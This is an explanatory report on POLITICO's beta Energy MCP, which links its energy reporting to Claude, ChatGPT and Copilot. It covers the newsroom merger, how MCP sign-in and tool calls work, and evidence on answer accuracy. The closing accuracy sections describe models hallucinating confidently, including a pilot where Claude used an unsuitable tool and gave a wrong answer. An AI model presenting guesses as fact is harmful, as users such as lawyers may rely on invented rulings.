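# POLITICO's test of its energy journalism inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot

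## What is POLITICO testing, and who can use it?

The Energy MCP is a service from the political news publisher POLITICO that lets subscribers draw on its energy reporting from inside an AI assistant. It works in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*, a POLITICO announcement carried by the trade magazine Editor & Publisher on 17 November 2026. The service is unfinished, and POLITICO is testing it with a small group of POLITICO Pro Energy subscribers in the United States and Europe, in a beta that runs into early 2027. Other Pro Energy subscribers do not have access.

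POLITICO describes the intended users as "business decisionmakers" and offers them its "distinctive reporting", but these phrases don't specify what an assistant can search. POLITICO's energy coverage ranges from morning newsletters to long investigations, and the company also owns an archive of specialist coverage going back decades. A service limited to this autumn's articles could help someone research last week's committee vote, but not how a pollution rule changed over ten years. The opening of the announcement doesn't give the number of testers, the price of the service, the dates of the reporting it covers, or what happens when the beta ends.

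The test began only months after POLITICO agreed to shut down two earlier AI tools disputed in an arbitration with its journalists' union, as NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports.

### Assistants, retrieval and MCP

Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot are AI assistants, products that answer questions in conversation. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The training text ends at a cut-off date, so a model on its own has no information about a vote in Congress last week. The training text may also be missing relevant articles because they were behind a paywall.

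Retrieval software searches a collection of documents when a question comes in and passes what it finds to the model, which writes its answer from those passages and its training. Nobody has to retrain the model each time a new article appears.

Retrieval also reduces hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. Without a source, a model can produce a plausible docket number for a case that never existed, in the same tone as a correct one. Retrieved articles give the model better material and the reader something to check, though a model can still misread an article or mix up details from two of them.

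The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside data and software. Anthropic created it in 2024 and, FedScoop reports, donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, an offshoot of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's Gemini have all adopted it. The owner of a collection sets up a program, called an MCP server, that receives an assistant's requests and returns material. The user sees only a connector to switch on.

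The name "Energy MCP" can be confusing because MCP is a standard that no publisher owns. POLITICO's Energy MCP is one service built on it.

The US Government Publishing Office, for example, now offers three ways to get the same data from its site for official documents, according to GovInfo: a website for people, an application programming interface (a channel through which one program requests data from another), and a public MCP server for language models. The server gives the same response to any model that makes the same request. With a common standard, a publisher can build most of the connection once instead of separately for each AI company, which is probably why POLITICO could begin with three rival assistants at once.

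U.S. Digital Corps' *MCP Report* gives a government's reason for making a collection available through AI systems: people increasingly use these systems to find and interpret data, and if agencies don't adapt, those people risk relying on outdated or unofficial sources. Publishers have a similar worry, but a commercial one. A subscriber who asks ChatGPT about a pipeline rule may get an answer based on someone else's article, and may start to doubt that the subscription is worth paying for.

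### What POLITICO Pro sells, and to whom

POLITICO Pro started in 2011 and serves people whose jobs depend on what governments do. American customers can buy a federal package, a states package or a combined one. Pro Europe, a separate product, covers the European Union and its member states. Each package covers a team, which can add seats as needed. Much of the package is software and data: trackers for bills and regulations, directories of lawmakers and their staff (updated daily), custom alerts, and tools for recording an organisation's dealings with officials.

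The American energy product has been called POLITICO Pro U.S. Intelligence – Energy & Environment since the end of August 2026. POLITICO Pro says it includes five daily newsletters, Pro's energy and environment articles and analysis, monthly online briefings where subscribers can question reporters, and the archive of E&E News, a specialist service that POLITICO bought in 2020. POLITICO Pro markets the bundle to public affairs staff, lawyers, utilities, advocacy groups and executives. Much of the work it describes for them is work that people now give to AI assistants, such as following a rule through an agency and the courts, or turning a week's developments into a client briefing.

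Most subscribers work in the private sector, though some customers are government agencies, according to E&E News' *A note to our readers*, which POLITICO published in February 2025 as rumours about federal payments to the company spread online. POLITICO has not published a breakdown of subscribers by sector. Fortune (2025) quoted Isaac Saul, founder of the independent newsletter Tangle, who called the rumours nonsense and said many agencies want the service and pay for it.

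In *Intelligence for Energy Decision-Makers*, a sales page from March 2026, POLITICO Pro says that POLITICO's energy reporting reaches every US Senate office, nearly every House office, the White House and 95% of the energy companies in the S&P 500. "Reaches" could include free newsletters and web pages as well as paid seats, so the 95% is not a count of customers, let alone of people who could join the beta.

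POLITICO does not list prices for its packages, but it offers prospective customers a demonstration and a 30-day trial. The best recent figure comes from Mark Stenberg of the trade publication Adweek, who puts base subscriptions at "several thousand dollars" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *Politico's strategy behind energy newsletters*). Fortune (2015) reported that subscribers paid from $10,000 to $300,000, when Pro had fewer than 2,000 of them. That range is too old to indicate current prices, but it suggests how far the price for a large client can rise above the base.

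### How POLITICO rebuilt its energy coverage in 2026

The reporting behind the Energy MCP comes from a newsroom that POLITICO reorganized in the months before the test. For five years, the company had run two separate energy operations. The larger, E&E News, published detailed, paid coverage of energy and environmental policy. Cyril Zaneski, who edited it for 21 years, wrote in a farewell letter that it had grown from a dozen reporters in 2005 to about 70 journalists and five daily editions by the time POLITICO bought it (reproduced in Roush, 2026, *E&E News executive editor Zaneski’s goodbye note*). The smaller, Pro Energy, had about a dozen people, and many of its readers were policy professionals in Washington.

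POLITICO merged its two energy teams in February 2026 under a single editorial director, Debra Kahn. In POLITICO Pro's *Strengthening and Expanding Our Energy Coverage* (2026), Kahn and the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, promised subscribers more reporting from the states, dedicated coverage of Texas, and closer attention to where federal policy and the energy industry meet. Kahn told the British trade title Press Gazette that the two teams had overlapped a good deal and that subscribers had been asking for more state-level coverage (Tobitt, 2026, *Politico says merger of energy teams has boosted Iran war coverage*).

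POLITICO laid off 3% of its staff in January, including some E&E journalists, and then offered buyouts across the newsroom. One in five members of the merged energy team left in March, and Tobitt counted 73 reporters and editors in April.

That number is hard to reconcile with POLITICO's own figures. POLITICO cited more than 100 reporters and editors in its February letter, and its current sales page for the energy product lists "90+ reporters". A team of 73 that has just lost 21% of its members would have had about 92 before, still fewer than the letter's figure. The larger totals may include journalists on other desks who write about energy part of the time, but POLITICO has not explained the difference.

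Less than a month after the merger, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz unsettled energy prices worldwide. POLITICO told Press Gazette that page views in its energy section rose 142% year over year in the first quarter, and that Pro Energy's reach (page views plus opened emails) had risen 115% so far that year. Kahn credited the new structure with sharper, more political stories. The structure may well have helped increase readership, but the war would have drawn readers to energy news anyway, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

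On 8 June POLITICO announced that it would retire the E&E name. A POLITICO executive assured Semafor, which broke the story, that this step involved no staff cuts. The journalists' union, the PEN Guild, was still furious. In a statement reprinted in *Union blindsided by E&E News closure* (Roush, 2026), the union said Schatz had told its leaders on 29 January that "The brands and the publications are not going away", just as staff were deciding whether to take a buyout. Six publications were now to close. According to the union, management replied that it had not lied and had settled the plan only the week before.

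The last edition of Greenwire, one of the six, went out on 21 August. E&E's site stopped publishing new articles on 31 August, and its archive became part of POLITICO Pro. Five newsletters took over, and Stenberg reported that POLITICO would put four of them behind the Pro paywall.

| Newsletter | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Energy | Federal energy policy in Congress, the White House and agencies | Pro subscribers |
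| Power Moves | Energy business, regulation and political influence | Pro subscribers |
| Morning Environment | Air, water, natural resources, public lands and climate impacts | Pro subscribers |
| State Power | State policy, utility commissions, permitting and the grid | Pro subscribers |
| Surge | The global politics of rising electricity demand | Outside the paywall |

*Politico releases energy team reorganization* (Roush, 2026) reproduces in full a staff memo of 27 July that shows who contributes to the newsletters. Surge has contributors in Brussels, Paris, London, Ottawa and Washington. State Power has its own lead author, three reporters covering Texas, and others in North Carolina, Missouri and Colorado, as well as the established teams in four state capitals. POLITICO also publishes energy news and analysis daily and, according to the memo, will continue to do so.

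### Does more energy reporting mean less climate reporting?

Some E&E readers objected to the change. David Ferris, a former E&E reporter, wrote that POLITICO's leaders "aren't committed to the specialized reporting that E&E's readership wants" and that the publication had been killed unnecessarily. *Does More Energy Reporting = Less Climate Reporting?* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, quotes Ferris but is more measured. It predicts more coverage of climate politics and less of climate policy, with fewer daily reports on committee hearings and policy briefs. It also notes that POLITICO renamed its California Climate newsletter California Currents the same week.

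POLITICO's stated reason is that the subject has changed. Its global editor-in-chief, Jonathan Greenberger, told Semafor that energy policy "used to be a specialty beat" and now drives economic, technological and geopolitical power. POLITICO said the California newsletter's new name better covered a conversation that includes energy, transport and the environment as well as climate, and that the reporting would stay the same. In a joint statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Greenberger and the chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, promised newsletters that would show how policy, politics and markets "reshape energy and climate".

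The staffing plan gives the critics less support than the names do. In the July memo, POLITICO kept two reporters on air and climate policy at the Environmental Protection Agency, assigned another who covers global climate negotiations to Surge, and enlarged the team on extreme weather and disasters. Martinson (2026) wrote in *What's coming next from the POLITICO environment team*, in the final Greenwire, that the extreme weather team would also follow climate science and adaptation. It would take a count of articles before and after August to settle whether readers of the five newsletters get as much climate policy as readers of Climatewire and Greenwire did.

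Semafor also made this shift, turning its climate newsletter into an energy one in 2024. It says professional audiences and advertisers are following the fight over energy supply more closely than before.

The dispute matters for the Energy MCP because an assistant can retrieve only what reporters have written. If POLITICO now sends fewer people to subcommittee hearings, a lawyer who asks next spring what a witness said at one may find nothing. The E&E archive would help with the years before August 2026, if the service includes it.

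### Why start with energy?

POLITICO's reasons for starting with energy have to be inferred from what it has said and done elsewhere. One likely reason is demand. In its February letter to subscribers, POLITICO said energy "comes up constantly" in its dealings with them. Its energy customers also include many large firms, which can pay for a new service and probably already pay for Copilot or one of its rivals.

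Energy was also the part of the newsroom that POLITICO had most recently reorganized. Its energy editors had been planning across the Atlantic since early 2026, when a memo in Talking Biz News set out the aim of "a truly global approach to energy coverage". A beta with testers on both continents fits that plan. Staff across the company still use more than six publishing systems, with separate ones for Pro in the United States and Pro in Europe, according to *How Politico has boosted AI innovation by moving to one headless CMS* (Tobitt, 2026). POLITICO is moving to a single system. "You have to build the plumbing in order to leverage the technology", said Francesca Barber, its executive vice president of product, audience and AI. Connecting one subject to an assistant is a smaller job than connecting the work of the 500 or more policy reporters POLITICO advertises.

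Energy coverage also suits AI assistants. Kahn called the boom in AI data centres "the case study" for the merged team because it cuts across so many beats. A utility that wants to know who will pay for new power lines may need stories from a state commission, Congress and Brussels. Newsletters deliver those stories on different mornings to different inboxes, whereas an assistant with access to all of them could, in principle, combine them in one answer.

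Competition may have led POLITICO to start its test sooner. S&P Global already offers energy forecasts, supply and demand data and expert commentary through MCP, for use in Copilot and other products. In October 2026, a month before POLITICO's announcement, Permeta (2026) launched FERC.ai, which searches the public filings of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of interstate electricity and gas, inside the same three assistants. An energy lawyer could therefore use both the filings and the market data in Claude before POLITICO's reporting was available there. These services compete with POLITICO for clients' budgets, but POLITICO can still report who lobbied for a filing and whether it has enough votes, which the filing itself seldom includes.

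## How does a question typed into an assistant reach POLITICO's reporting?

When a subscriber with the Energy MCP switched on types a question into Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot, the language model inside the assistant first decides whether POLITICO's reporting would help. If so, the model writes its own search query, and the assistant sends that query to POLITICO's server. The server sends back text, which the model uses to write an answer. MCP fixes the format of the messages between the assistant and the server. The companies that run the server and the model decide how the server searches and how the model uses the results.

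### The parts of the system

In MCP's terminology, the AI product is the host. The host creates a component called a client for each server that a user connects, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. A lawyer who has connected POLITICO, S&P Global and FERC.ai to Claude is therefore using one host and three clients.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the official specification, makes the host responsible for permissions, user consent and combining material from different servers. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs for its task. POLITICO's server should receive the model's query but not a draft contract the subscriber pasted in earlier, except for any details the model includes in the query.

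A server can either run on the user's own computer or run remotely and communicate over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A remote server typically handles many clients at once, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. POLITICO's server is almost certainly remote, because it has to reach subscribers through three companies' products. A local version would require installing software on every tester's computer, which few corporate IT departments would welcome.

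A server can offer an assistant tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a function the model can run, such as an archive search. A resource is data the assistant can load, such as the text of an article. A prompt, in this narrower sense, is a reusable template, and a publisher might supply one that asks for a one-page briefing on a named bill. A server doesn't have to offer all three, and a news archive could work with a single search tool.

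The messages are short texts in a format called JSON-RPC 2.0. A request carries an identifying number, the name of a method and any details the method needs. The response repeats the number so the client can match it to the request. A client sends `tools/list` to get a server's list of tools and `tools/call` to run one of them.

### The current version of the standard

MCP revisions are named by date. The latest, 2026-07-28, replaced one from November 2025. Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, but a group of maintainers led by David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky writes the specification. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set out the priorities for the next revision, which the two had worked out with the other core maintainers and several working groups. These include better ways to identify AI agents and security features for large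 organisations.

In *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide on the foundation's site, Jaiswal (2026) called the July revision the protocol's biggest update since launch. The main change made MCP stateless. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could keep a session open and treat later messages as part of it. Now every request carries a version number and a description of what the client can do, and the server can process it without referring to earlier ones. As Soria Parra and Delimarsky explain in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026), any copy of a server can therefore handle any request, which makes a busy service easier to run.

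The model has to write a complete query every time, because POLITICO's server receives only the query and not the rest of the conversation. If a subscriber asks about federal rules and then follows up with "And in Texas?", the model can work out the meaning from the conversation, but a search for "And in Texas?" would be useless. If a server needs to link one request to the next, it can return a short code that the model sends back with its next request. A news search could use such a code to fetch the second page of results.

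AI products adopt a new revision at different times. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published with the July release, said support was still rolling out across Claude products. If a client uses a version the server doesn't support, the server replies with the versions it accepts, and the client tries again. POLITICO began its test less than four months after the revision, so it may have to support more than one version for a while.

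Publishers now get some warning of changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it, so anything the maintainers marked in July 2026 should outlast POLITICO's beta.

### How a subscriber signs in

Sign-in is optional under MCP, and an organisation can run a server that is open to everyone. A publisher that charges thousands of dollars for its reporting has to check who is asking. MCP recommends OAuth for this, the system behind the familiar screens that ask whether one app may access an account held with another. If POLITICO follows the specification, signing in works roughly like this:

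1. The client contacts POLITICO's server without any credentials. The server refuses, with the error code 401, and points the client to an authorization server, the system that checks accounts. POLITICO could run that system itself or pay another company to do it.
2. The client opens a sign-in page in the subscriber's browser. The subscriber logs in there and approves the connection.
3. The authorization server passes a temporary code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it can present in place of a password.
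4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to POLITICO's server.

The subscriber types the password into the sign-in page, so the assistant never needs it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also requires a server to reject any token meant for a different service, so a token for S&P Global's data won't open POLITICO's archive.

Because the token comes with every request, POLITICO can check each search against the subscriber's current account. If a firm drops its subscription on Friday, the server can refuse its searches on Monday. If a token is valid but carries too few permissions, the server should respond with a different error, 403, and name the missing permission. POLITICO sells its federal and state coverage in separate packages and could use such permissions to keep them apart. The assistant might then ask the subscriber to approve wider access, but approval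 wouldn't add a package the firm hasn't bought.

The specification also lets a server offer different tools to different subscribers, so POLITICO could run one server and still give customers in Brussels and Washington different tools.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a lawyer at a utility has signed in and asks, "What have US regulators decided about connecting data centres to the grid?" POLITICO covers this subject closely. Its energy podcast, for example, has an episode about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission titled "FERC's big AI rule is coming".

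The assistant first gets a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. It combines POLITICO's tools with those from every other connected source and gives the model the full list. POLITICO writes its own descriptions, one of which might read, "Search POLITICO's reporting on energy policy in the United States and Europe." The assistant can keep a copy of the list for as long as the server suggests (five minutes in the official example), so changes to the wording may take a little while to reach the model.

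The model then picks a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that a model can find and run them without the user naming them. The model also writes the query, and its wording can affect the results. American regulators often call data centres "large loads". If POLITICO's search matches exact words, a query with the British spelling "data centres" could miss most of the American coverage. The phrase "US regulators" could mean the federal commission, the utility commissions of fifty states, or both.

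The opening of POLITICO's announcement, as carried by Editor & Publisher, doesn't name any tools, so the request below is an illustration with an invented tool name and inputs. It omits the version details that accompany every real request.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_energy_reporting",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "FERC decision large loads data centers grid connection",
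      "published_after": "2026-01-01",
      "max_results": 5
    }
  }
}
```

The assistant may show the lawyer this request and ask for permission to send it. The specification recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and each AI company decides how often to ask.

When the request arrives, the server checks the token and the inputs and then runs the search. MCP doesn't specify how to search, so POLITICO could match keywords or use software that compares meanings, so that a query about "large loads" also finds an article that mentions only "data centers". It could put the newest articles first, which would suit this question, or the most relevant ones, which might bring up a detailed story from before the final decision.

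POLITICO also decides how much text to return. A headline and two paragraphs may leave out an important qualification further down the article. Whole articles avoid that problem, but they hand more of what POLITICO sells to another company's software, and five long articles give the model a lot of irrelevant material to read. A response might look like this, again as an illustration and with placeholders instead of real reporting:

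```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Headline: (headline of the article)\nDate: (date of publication)\nLink: (address of the article)\nPassage: (paragraphs about the decision)"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The model can fix some failed searches. If it writes the date in the wrong format, the server can return an error message that explains the problem, and the model can correct the date and try again. A server can also ask for more information before it finishes a call. For example, POLITICO's server could ask the lawyer whether "regulators" means federal or state ones, if the assistant supports such questions.

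The model reads the search results and, if they aren't enough, looks for more information before writing its answer. It might run a second search for the state commissions, or get the text of a federal order through FERC.ai if the lawyer has connected that as well. A useful answer for a lawyer would separate what the commission has ordered from what it has only proposed, give the date of each step, and link each statement to its source article. The model can link to an article only if it has the address, so POLITICO has to include the address in its results, though MCP doesn't require the assistant to display it.

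### What POLITICO controls

POLITICO controls what the collection contains and what searches return. It can leave out certain kinds of article, withdraw one that turns out to be wrong, or attach a correction to the text it returns. It can also cap the number of searches. The specification requires every server to limit how fast clients can call its tools, which also makes it harder for an automated agent to copy an archive one search at a time.

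POLITICO can't make a model use its tool. A web search or a competitor's tool would also suit the question about data centres, and the model chooses from a list that includes all of them. It is more likely to choose POLITICO's tool if the tool has a clear description, or if the subscriber starts the question with "Using POLITICO's reporting". Modo Energy, which sells energy data and forecasts, publishes a guide for customers who use its MCP source in the same three assistants. The guide's advice on writing prompts "so Modo Energy data actually shows up in your answers" suggests that models don't always use a source that someone has connected.

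POLITICO also does not control the wording of the answer. Model Context Protocol covers only the exchange of information, and each application decides how its model uses what it receives. The model may shorten "the commission is expected to approve the rule" to "the commission approved the rule". POLITICO can ask for dates and links in a note returned with its results, and models often follow such notes but don't have to.

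POLITICO may not find out when an assistant summarizes a correct article inaccurately. Its server receives the queries and records the passages it returns, but the finished answer stays in the user's conversation with the assistant. POLITICO can learn of the mistake only if the user reports it or the AI company shares the answer. This may be one reason to start with a small group of subscribers who can describe what they see.

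### Adding a source to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot

Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot all use MCP, but the protocol leaves connections and consent to the host application, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each designed their own way to add a source. In a workplace account, the employer usually has to allow the source first.

In late 2025, the owner of a company's Claude account could add a connector for the whole organisation, and each employee then signed in to it separately. OpenAI let administrators of company ChatGPT accounts choose which connectors their staff could use. In the admin centre for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office software, an administrator could allow a Copilot add-on, block it or install it for particular employees. The companies revise these settings often, so the details may have changed since.

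Employer approval doesn't replace a subscription. S&P Global offers its energy data inside Microsoft 365 Copilot through Microsoft's online marketplace, but it sends new users to its own developer site to sign up. POLITICO could also handle sign-ups itself. If a law firm had 500 people on Claude and 20 POLITICO Pro seats, its administrator could switch the connector on for everyone, but only the 20 people with seats could sign in to POLITICO.

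An administrator would want to know who runs the server, what the tools can do and what information leaves the company. A tool that only searches articles should be easier to approve than one that can send email or change files. But approval at a bank or a utility can still take much longer than the set-up, especially if the security team has never assessed an MCP server. An official MCP extension, Enterprise Managed Authorization, is supposed to make approval easier by letting an employer control access through the system it already uses for staff logins.

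Beta users who work with two assistants would probably have to connect POLITICO to each one separately, because each assistant keeps its own clients and tokens.

### How MCP differs from web search, crawling, APIs and training

AI companies had several ways to obtain news articles before MCP. These methods differ mainly in when the software gets the text and what the publisher can do about it.

| Method | When the software gets the text | What the publisher can do |
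|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the model's release | Refuse or license the text in advance |
| Crawling | In bulk, usually before anyone asks a question | Block the crawler or put articles behind a paywall |
| Web search | When someone asks, with the help of an index that crawlers built | Block the search company's crawler or limit what it can read |
| Ordinary API | When another program requests it | Check each request and decide what to return |
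| MCP server | When a model calls a tool | Check each request, decide what to return and describe the tool to the model |

All three assistants in the test have web search, the closest alternative to an MCP connection. It covers far more than any one publisher does, but it may find only POLITICO's free energy articles and perhaps the headlines of the rest. An assistant with an MCP connection can search the paid reporting for someone who has paid for it. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, told Digiday that MCP could let people reach a publisher's content in whichever AI tool they choose.

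An MCP server differs less from an ordinary API, which also lets a publisher check every request and choose exactly what to return. But a programmer has to read the API's documentation and write code for it in advance, whereas an MCP server supplies descriptions that a model can use immediately. Many MCP servers are a layer on top of an existing API, and U.S. Digital Corps recommends them to government agencies for this reason. POLITICO may have built its server the same way.

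Training differs most from MCP. It adjusts the numbers inside a model to make it better at predicting its training text. The trained model may retain the gist of an article but not its source, and the publisher can't simply take the article back. The model's numbers don't change when it receives a passage through MCP. This also saves the time and expense of training, according to *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the US Government Publishing Office's announcement of its MCP server. An AI company could still save the conversation and train a later model on it, if its terms with the customer allow that.

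An assistant can combine these methods in one answer. If asked about data centres, it might take the background from its training, this morning's headline from the web and the details of a vote from POLITICO. Unless the answer has a link for each statement, the reader can't tell where each part came from.

### POLITICO's American and European systems

POLITICO's server can search only the articles it can reach, and these are spread across several publishing systems. Besides the two platforms for Pro, Tobitt lists separate ones for the American and European websites. Journalists in Europe write and edit in WordPress, while their American colleagues use Brightspot. Both are content management systems, the software in which a newsroom writes, stores and publishes its articles. There are also two mobile apps, each with its own team.

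The single system that POLITICO is adopting, Sanity, is "headless", meaning it stores articles separately from the design of any page, whereas a traditional system may tie an article closely to its web page. Sanity keeps the headline, author, date, subject and text as separate pieces of data, and a website, an app or an MCP server can each request the pieces it needs. POLITICO also wants to use Sanity to build prototypes and to find connections between stories its journalists file in different countries.

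This would help with the Energy MCP. The example search above covers only articles published after 1 January 2026. To run it across two systems, POLITICO has to make sure both record dates in the same way. If the American system labels a story "electricity" and the European system labels a similar one "power", a search by subject may find only one of them. Corrections also have to reach every copy of an article. None of this is especially difficult, but somebody has to do it for each system the server searches.

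POLITICO could search both collections before it finishes moving to Sanity by copying articles from each system into one index for the server to search. It was also planning to launch a global app by the end of 2026, with all of its free and paid journalism from the United States and Europe in one place for the first time. Whatever it builds to supply the app could presumably supply an MCP server too. POLITICO plans to merge its American and European websites later.

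The E&E News archive adds work because its articles come from a separate site and probably don't have the same labels as POLITICO's. Subscribers can read the archive through POLITICO Pro, but the assistant may not be able to search it.

POLITICO has testers in the United States and Europe, but each group might be able to search only the coverage in its own subscription. The lawyer's question about American regulators would probably work either way. A question comparing the rules for data centres in Texas and Ireland would need both sets of reporting. An assistant that could search only the American articles might fill in the Irish half from the open web without making clear that it didn't come from POLITICO. A tester could check whether the beta searches both by asking about a story that has appeared only in Pro Europe.

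## Are answers more accurate when an assistant can search a trusted source?

Access to a trusted source can make an assistant's answers much more accurate, provided the source contains the answer and the assistant searches it properly. The clearest evidence is a US government pilot in which a language model answered nearly every question about two federal databases correctly with an MCP server, but did far worse without one. Accuracy is harder to test with news, because an article can seldom be reduced to a single number. POLITICO has not published any accuracy results for the Energy MCP, although errors in its earlier AI products were part of its dispute with the journalists' union.

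### Four ways an answer can fail

To answer a question, the assistant has to call a tool, run a search and write the answer, and each step can fail. A correct answer can also have wrong citations.

| Failure | Example | What the subscriber sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't call POLITICO's tool | It answers from its training or the open web | An answer without POLITICO links |
| The search misses the right article | It finds a preview of a vote but not the story about the result | An out-of-date answer with POLITICO links |
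| The answer misstates the article | "Proposed" becomes "approved" | A wrong answer with a link to a correct article |
| The citation doesn't support the claim | The link leads to another story about the same company | An answer that may be right, with a link that can't confirm it |

POLITICO hasn't released success rates for these steps, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the model calls the tool for 90% of the questions that need it. The search then finds the right article 90% of the time, and the model reports that article accurately 95% of the time. The share of answers that survive all three steps is:

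0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.7695, or about 77%

Out of 1,000 questions, 100 never reach POLITICO's server, 90 reach it but retrieve the wrong articles, and the model misreports the right article in about 40 more. A company could truthfully advertise that its assistant summarizes articles with 95% accuracy even though almost a quarter of questions fail at one of these steps.

With these numbers, eliminating the model's misreadings of articles would raise the total only to 81%, while eliminating missed searches would raise it to about 86%. Answers that need two articles are less often sound, because the search has to succeed twice. If the two searches succeed or fail independently, a comparison of data centre rules in Texas and Ireland would be sound about 69% of the time.

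The 77% is the share of answers that are based on the right POLITICO article and report it accurately. The share of correct answers could be higher, since a model that skips the tool may still answer correctly from its training data or the web. The harm from a failed search also depends on what the model does next. A lawyer who is told "I found nothing on this" loses a few minutes, but an invented ruling could end up in a client memo.

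### The US Digital Corps pilot

The US Digital Corps is a federal fellowship for early-career technologists. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, tested language models on two public datasets in July and August 2025. CDC PLACES contains simple tables of health estimates for counties, towns and smaller areas. USAspending combines data on federal contracts, grants and loans from more than 400 government sources.

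The team first tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Google's Gemini (Gemini 2.5 Flash). It wrote 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending and asked each one ten times, always in a new chat. Some questions asked for a single figure, such as how much the federal health department awarded to non-profits in Texas in the 2022 financial year ($3.2 billion). Others asked how the agencies produced their data, or asked for a comparison.

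Both assistants did well on the questions about methods, probably because the documentation is ordinary text that they could find on the web or had seen in training. ChatGPT answered 93% of those questions correctly for PLACES and Gemini 88%, and both scored 100% for USAspending. But they were almost unable to look up figures. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong figure in 73% of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

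The models got many figures wrong because they confused dates. PLACES published its 2022 data in its 2024 release, but the models usually looked in the 2022 release. They could make the same mistake with a news archive, because a story from March may describe a rule that takes effect in September.

In the second round, Mendoza and colleagues checked whether the models had trouble finding the data or reading it. They gave GPT-4.1 six questions from each dataset, with seven versions of each question. Naming the dataset or asking for citations barely helped. When the researchers pasted in the data that a correct search would have returned, the model answered nearly every question correctly, so its errors came mostly from failing to find the data.

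For the third round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and connected it to Claude Sonnet 4, then asked the same questions with the server on and off. On ten new questions about PLACES, Claude gave no answers without the server and explained how to look up the data instead. With the server it got all ten right in every trial.

Without the server, Claude got 15 of the 22 USAspending questions wrong. The team had built tools for only part of this much larger system, enough to cover 19 of the questions. With the server on, Claude scored 89.5% on those, or 17 of 19. One miss happened because part of USAspending's own system was down, and the other answer was partly correct.

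The server didn't help with the three questions it had no tools for, and in some cases it made the answers worse. Claude had given no answer to some of them before, but now it used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong one. Mendoza and colleagues worried that people would trust a confident wrong answer more than an admission that the data wasn't available. The same problem could affect a POLITICO subscriber who asks about a period or country the service doesn't cover, since the model might piece together an answer from the most closely related articles.

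U.S. Digital Corps (2026) said in its announcement of the pilot that MCP had improved accuracy "by 95%", but the report gives a rise from 18% to 95%. The 95% figure is close to the average of Claude's scores on the two datasets. For the third round, the report's text gives ten trials per question, but a chart of the PLACES results gives five.

The pilot is good evidence that a well-built server can fix a retrieval problem, but it leaves out much of what POLITICO needs to know. Every question in the third round began by naming its source ("According to the CDC PLACES dataset" or "According to USAspending"), so the first failure in the table above had little chance to occur. Most questions about figures had one correct answer in one field of a database, whereas a question about a regulator's plans may depend on a sentence halfway down one of six articles. The same small team built the servers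 and chose the questions, so an outsider's questions might have exposed more gaps.

### How often models guess without a source

If a search fails, the model can either decline to answer or answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this choice. It started with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A wrong answer lowers a model's score, but declining to answer does not. Most tests don't penalise errors, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages AI companies to build models that attempt every question.

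The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in its standings was 1%, for a model called MiniCPM5-1B.

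A model with a rate of 60%, for example, gives wrong answers to 60% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not 60% of all questions. If it answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 21 of the other 35 and admit ignorance on 14. A model can therefore know a great deal and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that ranking doesn't measure how often the models guess.

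These results don't measure how accurate answers are with a source, because the models have to rely on what they learned in training. A model that often guesses from memory may still report an article faithfully when given the text. The rates matter for the Energy MCP when the model skips the tool or the search finds nothing, because the outcome could then depend on how readily the subscriber's model guesses.

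The newest scores also can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October. It removed some that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the best score for correct answers on the old set was 67%.

AI companies publish their own hallucination rates, which can look much lower because they use different questions and definitions. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Neither kind of figure measures how often an assistant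 misreports a particular publisher's articles.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

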